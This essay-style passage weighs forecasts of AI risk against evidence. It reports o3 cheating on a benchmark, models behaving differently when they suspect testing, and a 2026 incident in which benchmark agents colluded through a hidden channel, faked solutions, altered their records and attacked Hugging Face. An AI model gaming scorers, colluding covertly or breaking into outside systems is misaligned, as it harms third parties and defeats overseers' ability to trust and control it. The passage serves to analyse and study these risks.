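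Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial were to find five times as many successes with AI as without it. So they treated the trial as evidence about the risk, but not very strong evidence, because deliberately causing an epidemic takes much more than basic laboratory skills.

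In the earlier study, experts said their estimate would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. The 77 forecasters answered after o3 had done so, and their median was still 0.3%. This is a reason to be careful with estimates that depend on a future capability, since people may see the capability differently once it has arrived. It doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, because the forecasters were a different group and were given a slightly wider definition of an outbreak.

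### Warnings about cheating, testing and limits

Claims about alignment risk mostly concern what AI systems will do when nobody intends harm. Many of the best-known warnings predate the systems they now seem to describe.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. They expected such tricks to become more likely as AI systems grew more complex. This was partly an extrapolation, because researchers had already seen simple programs exploit flaws in their scoring. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. Amodei, Olah and colleagues were right about the kind of behaviour, but they hadn't predicted when it would occur or how common it would be.

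Another warning was that AI would behave well when people were testing it and differently afterwards. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak because it expects people to release it if it seems safe. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and took fewer secret actions when they did. This confirms part of what Bostrom described, but it doesn't show that the models had a plan for later, because a model could learn to be careful whenever a situation looks like a test without having any aim beyond the task.

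In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the earliest of these warnings, Steve Omohundro argued that unless designers took special care, even an AI built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other computers and gather resources, because all of these would help it win. His forecast is fairly specific about behaviour but again has no date. He derived it from a theory about what helps almost any goal, without looking at any particular AI system. Chess programs have become far better than any human and have done none of these things, so his example failed, although his defenders could say that chess programs don't reason about the world outside the game.

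None of the three warnings can be given a Brier score. We can say only that their authors named the behaviour in advance, when many people thought the idea far-fetched, and that something like it later occurred. That deserves some credit, because naming a new kind of failure is harder than extending a trend line. But a warning with no deadline can be confirmed at any time and almost never refuted, and a reader who remembers only these three will overlook others that have not come true.

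### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking case so far was in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

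The agents were supposed to work separately. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and while looking for ways to cheat, some discovered they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this channel. They worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer accept fake solutions, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked.

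The warnings from Omohundro and from Amodei and Olah both fit this incident well. The agents pursued a score by means that nobody intended, and they broke into another organisation's computers because it seemed useful. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for some hours joined in. At least one refused and, according to a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the activity malicious.

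The incident bears less clearly on the warning about tests. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed an interest in altering those records, and about 7% made small alterations. These agents expected the scorer to read the record and reject a solution found by the wrong route, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and they made little effort to disguise their written reasoning. An AI engaged in the kind of long deception Bostrom imagined would presumably have disguised its reasoning more carefully.

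All three warnings described a single system pursuing its own goal, and none mentioned agents cooperating. In this case, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others. METR attributes the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help "peers". A simple theory in which training produces agents that care only about their own score would not have predicted this, and might have led someone to expect less coordination than there was.

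People who think the risk is low can argue that the incident was mainly a security failure in an unusual setting. The agents were there to hack things, many had no legitimate way to succeed, and they found a channel that should have been closed. Their argument is partly right, but AI companies will make mistakes like these again, so a safety measure that works only when every task is possible and every channel is closed isn't very reassuring.

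The investigation also had limits. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. They had to rely on AI to read most of the records. Their agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, comes from a community that has long warned about AI risk, but the basic facts don't depend on her opinion.

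### Predictions that failed or are still disputed

Yudkowsky and his colleagues had written for years about how hard it would be to specify what people value. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this part of the alignment problem looked much easier than they had suggested, because GPT-4 could already tell whether an outcome was acceptable about as well as most people. They replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was to make it act on them.

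Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence. Most of the agents understood that the attack was wrong, as Barnett would expect, but they took part anyway, which is the gap between understanding and acting that Yudkowsky's side described. But much of the dispute was about what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had meant in their earlier writing, and the incident can't settle that. There would be less to argue about if they had registered a prediction about what language models would understand by 2023.

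Developers' own assessments also count against the most alarming claims about present systems. In September 2026, two months after the attack, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as low. Anthropic was judging its own product, and a low rating for one model is weak evidence about later ones. Still, people who claim that any capable AI will be dangerously misaligned should explain why millions of ordinary conversations go well. They could answer that an AI with bad aims would wait until it was stronger, which may be true. But that answer means good behaviour could never count against their view, so they can't fairly treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for it unless they say what they would expect to see if their view were false.

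The worried respondents to the AI Digest survey made a different kind of mistake about how society reacts to AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but the figure was about 0.6%. A few had forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected people to become alarmed about safety. Society's reaction helps determine whether a danger turns into a catastrophe.

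### How much a confirmed warning proves

Misbehaviour can help people judge whether alignment is hard, which a mathematics score can't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and a 50% chance that it is easy. They also think an incident like the attack on Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening by 2026 if alignment is hard, and a 30% chance if it is easy. After the incident, their probability that alignment is hard should rise to 67%. Someone who used a theory about training to predict the incident would also deserve more trust in their next prediction about misbehaviour.

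The size of the change depends on what the reassuring view predicted. Some people who think alignment is easy expect AI to hardly ever misbehave, and the incident counts against their view. Others expect AI to misbehave at first and developers to fix each problem as they find it. They might have given the incident the same 60% chance, in which case it shouldn't change anything.

The results of developers' attempts to fix the problem would distinguish these views better. If the chance that similar behaviour continues is 50% when alignment is hard and 10% when it is easy, then seeing it continue would raise the reader's probability that alignment is hard from 67% to about 91%, while seeing it stop would lower it to about 53%. The questions that METR couldn't investigate are therefore very important. METR wants investigators to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced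 the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even a good theory of misbehaviour would leave most of the argument for catastrophe untested. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of any larger ambition. The attack does give some mixed evidence about how well people contain AI that misbehaves. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had been going on for two days by then, and agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. None of this evidence concerns AI that is much more capable than the people trying to stop it.

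A year without a catastrophe wouldn't settle much either. Cotra forecast only a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026, so a quiet year wouldn't mean her forecast had failed.

Even if several of Carlsmith's six premises were confirmed, he and the superforecasters would still disagree widely about the chance of existential catastrophe. If everyone became certain of the third premise, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, the product of his 2021 probabilities would rise from about 5% to about 13%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise from about 0.2% to about 0.4%. The fourth premise is that AI systems seek power and do damage on the order of $1 trillion, far worse than anything that happened in July 2026. If that premise and the two about building and deploying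 powerful AI also came true, the chance of existential catastrophe would be 38% by Carlsmith's numbers and 2% by the superforecasters'.
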